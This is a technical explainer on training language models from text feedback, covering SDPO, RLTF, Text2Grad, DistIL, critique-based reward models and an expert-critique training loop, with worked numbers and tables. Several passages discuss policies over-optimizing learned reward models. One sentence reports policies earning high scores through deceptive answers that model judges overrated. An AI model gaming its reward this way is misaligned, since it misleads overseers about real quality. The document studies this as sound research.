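$$A_v = \log\frac{q_v}{p_v}$$

This value serves as the advantage in reinforcement learning, which determines how much an update raises or lowers a token's probability. It is positive for tokens that the feedback makes more likely.

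In answer B, the bug is in the token after `best =`. Suppose only two tokens are possible there:

| Next token | Student | Self-teacher, after "expected -2, got 0" | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `0` | 70% | 10% | $\ln(0.1/0.7) = -1.95$ |
| `nums` | 30% | 90% | $\ln(0.9/0.3) = 1.10$ |

One gradient step of size 0.5 on the two tokens' raw scores would cut the probability of `0` from 70% to about 55%. If the student and self-teacher both give the word `return` a probability of 99%, the advantage is zero and nothing changes. GRPO can't make this distinction because it gives every token in a failed answer, including the correct ones, the same negative advantage.

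SDPO takes little more time than GRPO, since recomputing probabilities is much faster than generating a new answer. It needs a self-teacher whose weights change slowly or not at all. When the self-teacher used the student's latest weights, accuracy on a coding benchmark peaked at 36.1% and training eventually diverged. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a self-teacher kept at its initial weights, and 49% to 51% with one whose weights slowly followed the student's.

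### Where SDPO's gain comes from

On LiveCodeBench v6, here 131 programming-contest problems from early 2025, Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers.

Error messages were only part of the feedback. When another attempt in the same group had solved the problem, SDPO put that solution in the self-teacher's prompt. According to the paper's description of the template, the error message appeared only if no attempt had succeeded. The model wrote these solutions itself, so they are not outside help, and GRPO also uses information about which attempts passed. But a self-teacher that is shown a correct program can copy from it, which is a different skill from diagnosing a faulty one.

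Hübotter and colleagues varied what the self-teacher had in its prompt:

| Added to the prompt | Self-teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Program output, such as error messages | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A correct solution | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both kinds | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both kinds and the original answer | 39.3% | 44.5% |

With both correct solutions and program output as feedback, the student gained 20.4 points over the untrained model. It gained 14.7 with correct solutions alone and 12.0 with program output alone, so their benefits partly overlap. Training with program output alone finished slightly below GRPO's 41.2%, although these runs stopped at step 60 and GRPO ran to step 80. Program output probably matters most on problems that no attempt has solved, where it is the only feedback the self-teacher has. Including the original answer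 hurt performance because the self-teacher tended to repeat it.

A second set of experiments, on science questions and tool use, had no text feedback. The only help was a correct answer from the same group, but SDPO still averaged 70.2% against GRPO's 66.6%. The experiments covered two models on five subjects, and most of SDPO's lead came from one of those ten combinations, Olmo3-7B-Instruct on chemistry, where it led by 23.3 points. Its average lead in the other nine was about 1 point, and GRPO won three of them.

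On coding, SDPO still beat GRPO when its advantages were averaged into a single number per answer, so its gain does not depend entirely on locating the error. Fine-tuning on the self-teacher's successful answers, which is close to ILF's last step, reached only 42.7%.

Text feedback alone is most clearly useful when a model trains on a single hard problem while trying to solve it. The model has no correct program to copy until it finds a solution, so it has to learn from the output of its failed attempts. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on problems that the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. SDPO needed a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to reach the same chance of a solution.

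### What happens on new problems

The coding experiments used the same 131 problems for training and evaluation. Training used half of each problem's tests, and evaluation used all of them. A program that passes half the tests for a problem will usually pass the rest, so the 48.8% result shows how well the model learned those problems and is weak evidence of how it would do on new ones.

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, repeated the experiment in October with half the problems held out. After 200 training steps, accuracy on the held-out problems had changed as follows:

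| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 points | −2.5 points |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 |

The original result did replicate. After 80 steps, SDPO was ahead of GRPO on the training problems, even when scored on tests it had not trained on. On the Qwen models, GRPO overtook it on these problems too after about 160 steps. SDPO also produced fewer distinct programs per problem, which is consistent with memorizing solutions.

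This is serious evidence against using SDPO to improve general coding ability, though the training set had only about 65 problems. SDPO might perform better with a larger set, which would leave less room for memorization.

The science experiments already used separate test questions, but SDPO had no overall lead there in the reproduction either. I calculate from the reproduction's Qwen3-8B results that SDPO averaged 66.1% and GRPO 67.0% on the subjects used for training. The difference was larger on other subjects. Training on chemistry with SDPO lowered accuracy elsewhere by an average of 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it by 1.6. SDPO did better than GRPO on the remaining subjects only after training on tool use.

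*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) suggests a cause. Kim, Luo and colleagues gave a reasoning model 100 mathematics problems, with and without the full solution. Its answers averaged 13,054 tokens and about 180 words such as "wait" and "maybe" without the solution, compared with 1,873 tokens and about 9 such words with it. A model that has the solution doesn't need to express doubt, but a student that copies its confident style will be less likely to notice mistakes.

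They tested this by fine-tuning the model on 800 correct answers written without help and, separately, on 800 correct answers written with the solution in view. The first set lowered its score on the 2024 AIME competition slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%, while the second lowered it to 20.2%. SDPO with full solutions also lowered the AIME score, by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly. In *Rebellious Student* (2026), SDPO on mathematics reduced the score of Qwen3-8B-Base to zero within 20 steps.

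Keeping only the solution's short write-up, without the reasoning, did less damage. Error messages reveal even less, so they may be safer than solutions, but these experiments did not test them. Anyone using SDPO should check performance on held-out problems and other subjects throughout training.

### RLTF: learning from the second attempt

Song and colleagues use the model's second attempt to train it to make a better first attempt. They call this setting reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF) and propose two methods for it.

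The first, RLTF-SD, starts with the original prompt $x_0$ and a first answer. A judge writes a critique, and the model uses it to write a second answer $y_1$. Training then changes the probability of $y_1$ given the original prompt alone:

$$\nabla = \mathbb{E}\big[A(y_1)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x_0)\big]$$

If $y_1$ is the corrected `largest`, its advantage $A(y_1)$ should be positive, so the model becomes more likely to write it without the critique. This is like ILF, except that the model keeps training on fresh answers and also learns from failed revisions, which get negative advantages.

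The advantage needs a baseline, a typical reward to subtract. GRPO's usual choice would be the average reward of the second attempts, which works badly when the critiques are good. Suppose 95% of second attempts succeed and each prompt has 8 of them. The chance that all 8 get the same reward is

$$0.95^8 + 0.05^8 \approx 0.66$$

About two thirds of prompts produce groups with identical rewards, which provide no training signal, and this share grows as the critiques improve.

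Song and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of the first attempts from the reward of each second attempt. If 2 of 8 first attempts pass and all 8 second attempts pass, each second attempt has an advantage of $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. A correct second attempt has zero advantage only when all the first attempts are correct, and the model then has little left to learn from that prompt.

A strict derivation would also multiply each update by $\pi(y_1 \mid x_0)/\pi(y_1 \mid x_1)$, where $x_1$ is the prompt with the critique, because the model generated $y_1$ from $x_1$, not $x_0$. This ratio is a product over all tokens and can be tiny. If each of 200 tokens is 5% less likely without the critique, the ratio is $0.95^{200}$, or about 0.00004. RLTF-SD omits the ratio, which biases the gradient, but training was more stable and results were better than with clipped versions of the ratio. The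 first-attempt baseline also outperformed the second-attempt baseline.

The second method, RLTF-FM, adds a task to ordinary multi-turn training. The model reads its own answer and predicts the judge's critique, with a loss of $-\log \pi(c \mid x, y)$ for critique $c$. To predict "this fails on negative numbers" after reading answer B, the model has to connect `best = 0` with that failure, and it may then use that connection when writing new answers.

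Training on critiques gives the model a signal even when every attempt fails. The original model solved only 0.1% of Binary Matrix puzzles, so reward alone would have provided a positive signal about once per thousand attempts. Training on critiques also lets the model critique and revise its own answers afterward, though the benefit leveled off after a few rounds.

These are the first-attempt results after training:

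| Task | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024, trained on DeepMath | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
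| LitBench stories, out of 10 | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench, out of 10 | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains are very large on two of the puzzles and modest on mathematics. On AIME, the lead over two-attempt GRPO is about a quarter of one problem. The writing models trained only on stories, which probably explains why they improved less on WritingBench, where the tasks are more varied.

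RLTF-SD did worse when the judge's feedback covered only whether the previous answer was correct, so the content of the critiques mattered. But the judge was Qwen3-235B, a model about 30 times the size of the one in training, so some of what the smaller model learned may be the larger model's knowledge. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained on Qwen3-235B's own answers, so it doesn't show whether critiques are a better way to transfer that knowledge. A developer without a much stronger judge should expect smaller gains.

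### Text2Grad: rewarding parts of an answer

SDPO and RLTF-SD leave the model to work out which part of an answer a critique refers to. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, make that link explicit before training the policy. (*Text2Grad* appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.)

The method has three stages. First, GPT-4o reasons about an answer's quality, writes a critique, and quotes the passages the critique praises or faults. Second, a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B learns to write the critique and list the passages itself. Third, PPO trains the policy with a separate reward for each token: +1 in a praised passage, −1 in a faulted one, and 0 elsewhere.

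For answer B, the critique might read: "The comparison is right, but starting from 0 fails on negative numbers." The rewards would be:

| Part of answer B | Reward per token |
|---|---|
| `best = 0` | −1 |
| `if n > best` | +1 |
| Everything else | 0 |

PPO also passes a share of each reward back to earlier tokens, because they led to the rewarded passage. With a discount of 0.95 per token, a token ten places before a single −1 receives −0.60. The paper argues from this discount that token rewards are nearly three times as effective as a reward at the end of the answer for crediting a token 20 places before the end. That ratio is $1/0.95^{20}$, which describes the weighting and doesn't measure how fast a model learns.

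The scheme leaves room for over-optimization because every token in a praised passage earns a point. A long comment that the critic praises can therefore outweigh the bug in `best = 0`. Developers can check for this by watching whether praised passages keep getting longer.

Wang and colleagues compared several methods on code, summaries and general questions:

| Training | Code, average of four tests | Summaries, ROUGE-L | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
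|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training or RL | 61.1% | 19.5 | 22.6 |
| DPO | 61.0% | 22.4 | 32.6 |
| ILF | 62.3% | 25.9 | 30.1 |
| PPO with one reward per answer | 62.5% | 26.2 | 32.4 |
| Text2Grad without GPT-4o's reasoning | 59.2% | 27.5 | 28.6 |
| Text2Grad | 66.1% | 29.1 | 34.7 |

Text2Grad leads PPO by 2.9 points on ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary's wording follows a reference summary. (The paper's text gives this lead as 6.7 points, but that is the gap to DPO.) The lead on code is 3.6 points, and the method also led on a second model, Mistral-7B.

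In the fifth row, GPT-4o marked passages without first explaining its judgment, and the trained model wrote worse code than the untrained one. The paper takes this as evidence that the written explanation is essential. But GPT-4o may simply mark passages more accurately after reasoning about them, in which case the explanation helps the annotator more than the policy. Marking more of the text did not make up for the lack of an explanation. A version that gave rewards to about 70% of tokens scored only 19.6 on summaries, because most of the labeled tokens were function words.

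The quality of the reward model's marks varies a lot by task. Measured against GPT-4o's marks, its precision was 84% and its recall 71% on code, but only 46% and 22% on general questions. The paper argues, reasonably, that missing a fault is less harmful than inventing one, but by that standard 46% precision is poor. This low precision may explain why the method's lead over PPO on general questions is small.

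For code, Text2Grad is compared with a PPO baseline that used a learned reward model, but not with a policy trained directly on whether its programs pass the tests that come with the training problems. That comparison would be more relevant, because such a policy would take less compute and might do as well. Text2Grad looks more useful for summaries and other long texts, where tests aren't available and a critique often concerns one sentence.

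### Why a better teacher can make a student worse

Self-distillation assumes that the model does better when given feedback, so the student should improve by moving towards the model with feedback. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that this can fail in two ways.

The first problem is the direction of the step. Their counterexample has three possible answers, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. To see how it works, suppose that A earns 1, B earns 0.5 because it passes half the tests, and a third function that crashes earns 0. The probabilities below are mine:

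| | A | B | Crashing function | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.350 |
| Self-teacher | 60% | 1% | 39% | 0.605 |
| Student after a small SDPO step | 14% | 39% | 47% | 0.337 |
| Student after a small DistIL step | 15% | 45% | 40% | 0.376 |

The SDPO step lowers the average reward even though the self-teacher is much better than the student. An idealized step multiplies each answer's probability by a small power (here 0.1) of the ratio between its self-teacher and student probabilities, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. B's probability under the self-teacher is one-fiftieth of its probability under the student, so the step reduces it sharply. Rescaling spreads the lost probability over the other two answers in proportion to their probabilities, and most of it goes to the crashing function.

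In this example the damage is temporary. If the self-teacher stayed fixed and the steps continued, the student would eventually match it and earn 0.605. In practice the self-teacher changes along with the student, so this recovery isn't guaranteed.

The second problem can leave the student permanently worse off. SDPO compares the student and self-teacher at each token but does not account for how earlier tokens led there. Suppose the student chooses between two approaches, and the feedback reveals trouble only several lines into one of them. SDPO corrects those later lines but does not make the bad approach less likely. The paper constructs a two-step example where SDPO's gradient for the first step is exactly zero. The student stays at an average reward of 1/3, while training with the full gradient reaches 2/5.

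The proposed remedy, DistIL, changes both parts. It replaces the divergence with a cross-entropy weighted by the self-teacher's probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DistIL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[-\sum_t \sum_v q_t(v) \log p_t(v)\Big]$$

Here $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the student's and self-teacher's probabilities at position $t$. An idealized step on this loss moves the student in a straight line towards the self-teacher, as in the last row of the table, so a better self-teacher always produces a better student. The proof assumes that the mix of partial answers stays fixed during the step and that the student can represent the change. In DistIL, each token's penalty also includes the loss at later positions, which makes the bad approach less likely. Computing the loss requires only samples from the teacher, so a person or an outside model could be the teacher.

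Cross-entropy is high wherever the teacher's next-token distribution is spread out, even if the student's distribution matches it exactly. Penalizing earlier tokens for this may make the student less likely to choose tokens that leave many reasonable continuations. That could reduce the variety of its answers or the expressions of doubt that Kim and colleagues found useful.

DistIL's measured gains are smaller than the theory might suggest. On LiveCodeBench v6, DistIL scored 48.2%, SDPO 46.7% and GRPO 40.5%. The setup followed SDPO's, so it probably has the same weakness of testing on the training problems. On the four science subjects, DistIL led SDPO by an average of 3.1 points for both models. DistIL also improved on the original models after training on 738 mathematics problems that a similar model had failed 512 times each, with the full correct solution as feedback. Training with GRPO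 on the same problems produced no gain.

The counterexamples are artificial, and a proof that SDPO can fail doesn't show how often it does. Adhinarta and colleagues provide some evidence on that by comparing SDPO's gradient with the one that would raise the reward on held-out problems. On Qwen3 models, SDPO's gradient matched that one less well than GRPO's did and often pointed away from it. For now, DistIL is the better-founded version of self-distillation, but it still needs to be tested on new coding problems.

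### A test in which feedback did not help

In *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, Barnes (2026) tested SDPO on KernelBench, which scores models on writing short GPU programs that are both correct and faster than a standard version. Barnes used SDPO to adapt GPT-OSS-120B, already trained on similar tasks with GRPO, to five new tasks. In one condition, the self-teacher's prompt contained only the task. In the other, it also included the compiler's messages, the program's correctness and speed, and a correct solution if one existed.

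| Self-teacher's prompt | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full feedback | 35.6% | 18.8% | 24.4% | 26.3% ± 8.6 |
| Task only | 38.8% | 23.8% | 28.8% | 30.4% ± 7.6 |

A seed fixes the random choices in a run, so the two runs in each column form a matched pair. Feedback scored 3 to 5 points lower in all three pairs, so the result is more consistent than the wide spreads suggest. But if feedback made no difference, one condition or the other would still score higher in all three pairs a quarter of the time.

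It is also unclear how much either version learned. If the self-teacher has the same prompt and weights as the student, the two assign the same probability to every token, so every advantage is zero. For seed 42, the paper reports a score of 37.5% before any adaptation. The full-feedback version ended 1.9 points below that and the task-only version 1.3 points above it. Neither difference means much, because the starting score comes from 160 attempts.

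Barnes suggests that feedback is redundant when the reward is already detailed, such as a measured speed, or when the model is large enough to anticipate the errors. Both explanations are possible, but results from one model on five tasks can't distinguish between them. The test also covers only adapting a model to particular tasks just before it solves them, which differs from training it to do better on unseen tasks.

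A more useful experiment would combine the kinds of feedback tested by Hübotter and colleagues with the held-out problems used by Adhinarta and colleagues. Models could be trained with error messages, correct solutions, both or neither, then compared on the held-out problems. This would show whether the text feedback improves first attempts at new problems or only helps the models remember answers.

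## Training a reward model on critiques

Training the policy on a critique corrects one answer, whereas a reward model trained on the same critique may learn what the expert looks for and then judge answers the expert never reads. This is useful because reinforcement learning needs many judgments. In one experiment with short stories, training directly on an expert's scores took roughly 150,000 graded stories. At ten minutes a story, a human expert would need 25,000 hours to grade them, but only 500 hours to write 3,000 critiques for a reward model. However, the policy then trains against an imitation of the expert, which it can over-optimize.

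### Writing a critique before the score

Ordinary reward models, including the regression models above, read an answer and output a number without writing anything. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, had the reward model write a critique first. For answer B, the buggy version of `largest`, it might write "starting from 0 fails on lists of negative numbers" and then give a low score with that sentence in view. Training has three steps:

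1. Fine-tune a language model to write critiques, using examples from a stronger source.
2. Have the fine-tuned model critique every answer in the dataset, and replace the original critiques with its own.
3. Add a layer that outputs a score, and train it on preference pairs with the model's own critiques in the input.

The loss in the third step is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c, \hat c_c) - r(x, y_r, \hat c_r)\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{critique}}$$

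where $\hat c_c$ and $\hat c_r$ are the model's critiques of the chosen and rejected answers. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss with critiques as extra input. The second, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the model in practice at writing them.

The second step keeps the reward model from relying too much on its own critiques. Critiques from the stronger source catch most bugs, so a reward model trained on them learns to treat a critique without complaints as a sign of a good answer. In use, it gives the same weight to its own critiques, which miss more bugs. Skipping the step lowered the win rate of the best of 16 answers by 3.3 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 1.6 points for a 70-billion-parameter one, more than the 1.8 and 0.9 points that the full method gained over an ordinary reward model. *MuseCritic* (2026), which scores songs, also replaces the teacher's critiques with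 the model's own before the model learns to score.

On RewardBench, the full method beat ordinary reward models by 4.65 points at 8 billion parameters and 5.84 at 70 billion. However, the original critiques came from Llama-3.1-405B, and the ordinary reward models had no access to them, so some of the gain may come from the larger model's knowledge rather than from writing a critique before scoring. Evidence on human critiques from that period is thin. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) mentions an early experiment in which a small set of human critiques gave slightly higher accuracy than critiques by GPT-4 Turbo.

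Many later reward models write the verdict as text too. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) points out that such models can rate one answer or compare two. *CE-RM* (2026) uses ratings as the reward for GRPO, which steadily improved Qwen3-8B over 250 training steps.

### Rewarding the critique as well as the verdict

Developers often train these text-writing models by reinforcement learning, rewarding each verdict that matches the human preference. A model that guesses between two answers is right half the time, and training reinforces whatever critique came before the lucky guess. If the human preferred A, "A is better because it uses slices" gets the same reward as "A is better because B fails on negative numbers".

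*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) adds a reward for agreement with a human critique. The reward combines precision (the share of the model's points that the person also made) with recall (the share of the person's points that the model also made). In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to preference pairs without human critiques. They use 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 pairs with only a preference.

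During training, one helper model lists the points that a good critique of the pair should make. A second helper counts how many the critique gets right ($m$), leaves out ($u$) or gets wrong ($e$). The critique's score is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

If the list has three points, a critique that gets two right and omits the third scores 4/5, or 0.8. If it gets the third wrong instead, it scores 4/6, or 0.67. The reward is 1 plus a multiple of $q$ if the verdict is correct, and 0 if the verdict is wrong, however good the critique is.

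| Training of the reward model | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Reward for correct verdicts only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Added reward for similarity to human critiques | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

These are average accuracies on seven benchmarks. The simpler use of human critiques made almost no difference, while EnGRICH gained about 3 points over verdicts alone. Its critiques also helped two other models revise answers more successfully, which is better evidence of the critiques' quality than the verdicts are. The gains carried over to policy training. After 100 steps of GRPO, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 39.6 to 42.8 on AlpacaEval 2 with the EnGRICH reward model, and to 40.5 with one trained only on verdicts.

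It is less clear how much of this comes from the human critiques. Qwen3.7-Max, a much larger model, turned the critiques into lists of points and labeled the examples for the second helper, so its judgment also entered the training data. Li and colleagues found that results improved as the number of human critiques increased from zero to 12,000, but the run with zero critiques also lacked Qwen3.7-Max's lists. A better control would have Qwen3.7-Max write the lists without seeing any critiques.

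### WildReward: users' comments as ratings

Users write many more comments than experts do. Peng and colleagues used their 186,000 user reactions to train a reward model called WildReward. A language model read each follow-up message and scored the answer before it: 1 for an outright rejection, 2 for a correction, 3 for a message that engaged positively with the answer, and 4 for clear satisfaction. The researchers dropped most unclear messages but kept those that closely resembled a positive message within two turns, which added about 12,000 positive examples.

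WildReward trains with an ordinal loss like the one described earlier, and its reward is the expected score:

$$R(x, y) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(\text{score} > k)$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the reward is 2.6. A separate step converts each user comment to a rating before WildReward learns from it, so the reward model never receives the user's words. "You forgot negative numbers" and "the variable names are confusing" both become a rating of 2.

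A reward model trained on users' reactions still works fairly well. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.0% on RewardBench, below seven of the eight conventional reward models it was compared with. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where style and length can mislead a judge, it scored 69.7%, while the best conventional model scored 62.8%. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because users often complain about answers that are long and wrong. With the same amount of data, reactions from ten times as many users also produced a better reward model.

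Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was then trained with DPO on pairs made of the best and worst of eight fresh answers to each prompt, as scored by WildReward. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1% to 62.6%, compared with 60.4% for ArmoRM, a conventional reward model. Pairs built from stored answers gave 58.6%. None of these comparisons includes a reward model that learned from the comments as text, so they don't show what was lost by converting the comments to ratings.

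### A loop with an expert, a reward model and a policy

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how many critiques a reward model needs on two tasks that no program can check. A strong language model stood in for the human expert:

| | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a 1,000-word story on a given topic | Plan the best first experiment for a proposal in AI alignment research |
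| Policy | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Training and test prompts | 500 and 150 | About 300 and 60 |

For each answer it graded, the expert wrote a detailed critique and then a score from 0 to 100. The reward model started as a copy of the policy, so Qwen3-8B graded its own stories. Training repeated four steps:

1. Train the policy against the reward model.
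2. Have the expert grade a small sample from time to time, and stop when its scores begin to fall.
3. Collect expert critiques of the policy's latest answers.
4. Update the reward model with them, and resume training.

The critiques have to cover recent answers because training gives the policy new faults. Ye and Benton checked this by retraining the story policy from scratch against reward models from different rounds. The policy reached the best achievable score with the reward models from the second and third rounds, but not with the first, which was trained only on critiques of the untrained policy's stories.

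Step 2 applies to reward models that learn through their prompts. Fine-tuned reward models resisted over-optimization better, so Ye and Benton simply updated them every few hundred steps.

### Performance gap recovered

The study measures success as the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{S_{\text{method}} - S_{\text{start}}}{S_{\text{max}} - S_{\text{start}}}$$

Here $S$ is the expert's average score for the policy's answers. $S_{\text{start}}$ is the score before training, and $S_{\text{max}}$ is the score after training directly on the expert's scores. Training that way would be far too expensive with a human expert.

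The gap between the starting score and the score after direct training was 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. If the starting score on stories were 40, direct training would raise it to 79. A method that ended at 71.2 would gain 31.2 points and recover 80% of the gap, while one that ended at 53.65 would recover 35%. On research plans, 35% of the gap is only 6.3 points.

The maximum depends partly on judgment. Direct training eventually led to mode collapse, in which a policy gives much the same answer every time, and Ye and Benton chose by hand where to cut the training off. A different cutoff would change every percentage.

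### What each method recovered

| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model with the expert's grading instructions only | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics in the reward model's prompt | Up to 35%, 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Few-shot examples, the same for all prompts | Little gain | Little gain |
| Few-shot examples chosen for each prompt | About 35%, with some 5,000 samples | No gain |
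| Fine-tuning, smaller datasets | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, largest dataset | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

An expert sample is one answer graded by the expert, and the savings are relative to direct training.

To create a rubric, the expert model read ten answers, along with its own gradings and the reward model's, and then wrote detailed grading instructions. For stories, it wrote 20 rubrics, and the three whose scores agreed best with the expert's were used together for grading. Most of the roughly 3,000 expert samples were used to choose between rubrics and watch for over-optimization, so writing the rubrics took very few critiques.

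The first rubrics helped with stories, but later rounds added little. On research plans, rubrics did no better than the original instructions. Ye and Benton suggest that a more capable model may need less explicit guidance on grading.

Few-shot prompting puts complete examples of the expert's grading in the reward model's prompt. With five examples for all stories, some prompts agreed well with the expert at first, but the policy over-optimized them faster than it did rubrics. The researchers also tried to choose more informative answers for the expert to grade, either those on which the reward model's own scores varied most or those on which it disagreed most with the expert, but random selection worked equally well.

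Fine-tuning was much more effective. The reward model learned to reproduce the expert's whole assessment, from the critique to the score. The smallest version started with 3,000 graded stories and added 1,500 in each round. Fine-tuning on only a few examples initially reduced Qwen3-8B's agreement with the expert. "A few critiques" therefore means several thousand here. Writing 7,500 critiques, about one twentieth of the number used in direct training, would take a human expert 1,250 hours at ten minutes each.

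### Changing the prompt instead of the weights

Feedback can also improve a model's prompts without changing its weights. GEPA keeps a collection of prompts, has a language model reflect on how they performed, and uses those reflections to write new ones. Feedback Descent does something similar for any text that an evaluator can comment on. An editor model reads the best versions so far and all the comments on them, then writes a new one. According to Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say*, Feedback Descent performed about as well as GEPA and better than GRPO on four prompt-writing tasks. In a search for drug molecules, it needed 3.8 times fewer simulations than a specialized reinforcement-learning method.

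Ye and Benton tried GEPA's approach on their tasks, with expert budgets from hundreds to thousands of samples. It recovered none of the gap on stories and 25% of it on research plans. Better instructions apparently improved Haiku's work somewhat, but not Qwen3-8B's. Optimizing the prompt first is sensible because it takes few resources, but on these tasks the larger gains required training the weights.

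### Do the critiques matter, or only the form?

Ye and Benton conclude that full written feedback is important. They trained another reward model to predict the expert's score directly from stories, using as much data as the largest fine-tuning run. The policy over-optimized it within 200 steps in every round. Each update restored the reward model's agreement with the expert, but the agreement soon collapsed again.

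That reward model also wrote nothing before scoring, whereas the fine-tuned reward models wrote a full assessment and then the score as text. Instead, a separate output layer predicted the score as a number. It was trained with the Huber loss, which penalizes small errors by their square and large ones in proportion to their size. Because of the difference in writing, the comparison can't separate the value of the expert's critiques from the value of writing any assessment.

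A second comparison avoids this problem. Ye and Benton showed the reward model an expert critique and had it write its own assessment and score. They discarded assessments that mentioned the critique, then trained the reward model to produce the remaining assessments and scores from the story alone. (SDPO's self-teacher works on a similar principle.) This recovered about 80% of the gap whether or not the reward model had also seen the expert's score. The score may add little because the expert bases it on the critique it has just written. The result is encouraging for human experts who would rather comment than choose a number, but the comparison still doesn't include a reward model that writes text and is trained on scores alone.

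Two other studies come closer to that test, and at first they seem to disagree. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the expert. Policies quickly over-optimized reward models that output only a score, but those trained with reward models that reasoned in writing first reached high expert scores. This required the reward models to learn from the expert's own reasoning. Training them by reinforcement learning on the expert's scores alone did not work as well, and neither did giving the expert's rubrics to reward models that output only a score.

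In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found nearly the opposite on creative writing. Reward models that gave only a verdict produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons, although those that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed test set. With 4-billion-parameter models, the policy's Elo peaked at 961 when the reward model gave only a verdict. When the reward model reasoned first, the policy's Elo peaked at 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460.

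The expert in that study was a model that gave verdicts without reasons, so the reward models that reasoned had no expert reasoning to learn from. They were trained by reinforcement learning on verdicts, much like the weaker versions in the study with gpt-oss-120b. Writing before scoring may do little by itself, and the benefit may come from learning the expert's reasons. This explanation would fit both results and support Ye and Benton's conclusion. It is tentative because Raychev and colleagues used a different training method for each kind of reward model, and a follow-up with another evaluator was inconclusive.

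A direct test would train two copies of a text-writing reward model on the same stories. One would learn from the expert's critiques and scores, and the other would write its own critiques and be rewarded when its score matched the expert's.

### A model in place of the expert

Claude Opus is a convenient but unusual expert. It can grade 20,000 stories under the same instructions, while people tire, disagree, and write shorter comments. Its scores vary by a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points when it grades the same answer repeatedly, but this noise is probably much simpler than disagreement between editors. Fine-tuning on Claude's critiques may pass on some of its general skill at judging text as well as its particular standards.

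The same model, Opus, also supplied the final scores, and the study reports no human ratings. A policy could therefore raise its score by learning what Opus rates highly, without giving better answers. In the study with gpt-oss-120b, the policies reached their high scores largely through deceptive answers that the expert model and other model judges overrated. Ye and Benton's results don't show that this happened with Opus, but a developer should have people read some of the answers before trusting a recovered gap.

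The study covers two tasks and two policies, with one or two random seeds per method. The broad contrast between prompting and fine-tuning is large enough to be reliable at this scale, but smaller differences, such as the one between rubrics and the original instructions on research plans, may not be.

### Advantage correlation

A developer would like to know whether a reward model is good enough before spending money on reinforcement learning. Ye and Benton use advantage correlation, which measures whether the reward model and the expert agree on which answers to the same prompt are better. An answer's advantage $A$ is its score minus the average score for that prompt:

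$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_y[A_{\text{expert}}\,A_{\text{reward}} \mid x]}{\sigma[A_{\text{expert}} \mid x]\;\sigma[A_{\text{reward}} \mid x]}\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across answers to one prompt. For four answers, the calculation might look like this:

| Answer | Expert's score | Expert's advantage | Reward model's score | Reward model's advantage | Product |
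|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 70 | 10 | 200 |
| 2 | 60 | 0 | 70 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 50 | −10 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 50 | −10 | 40 | −20 | 200 |

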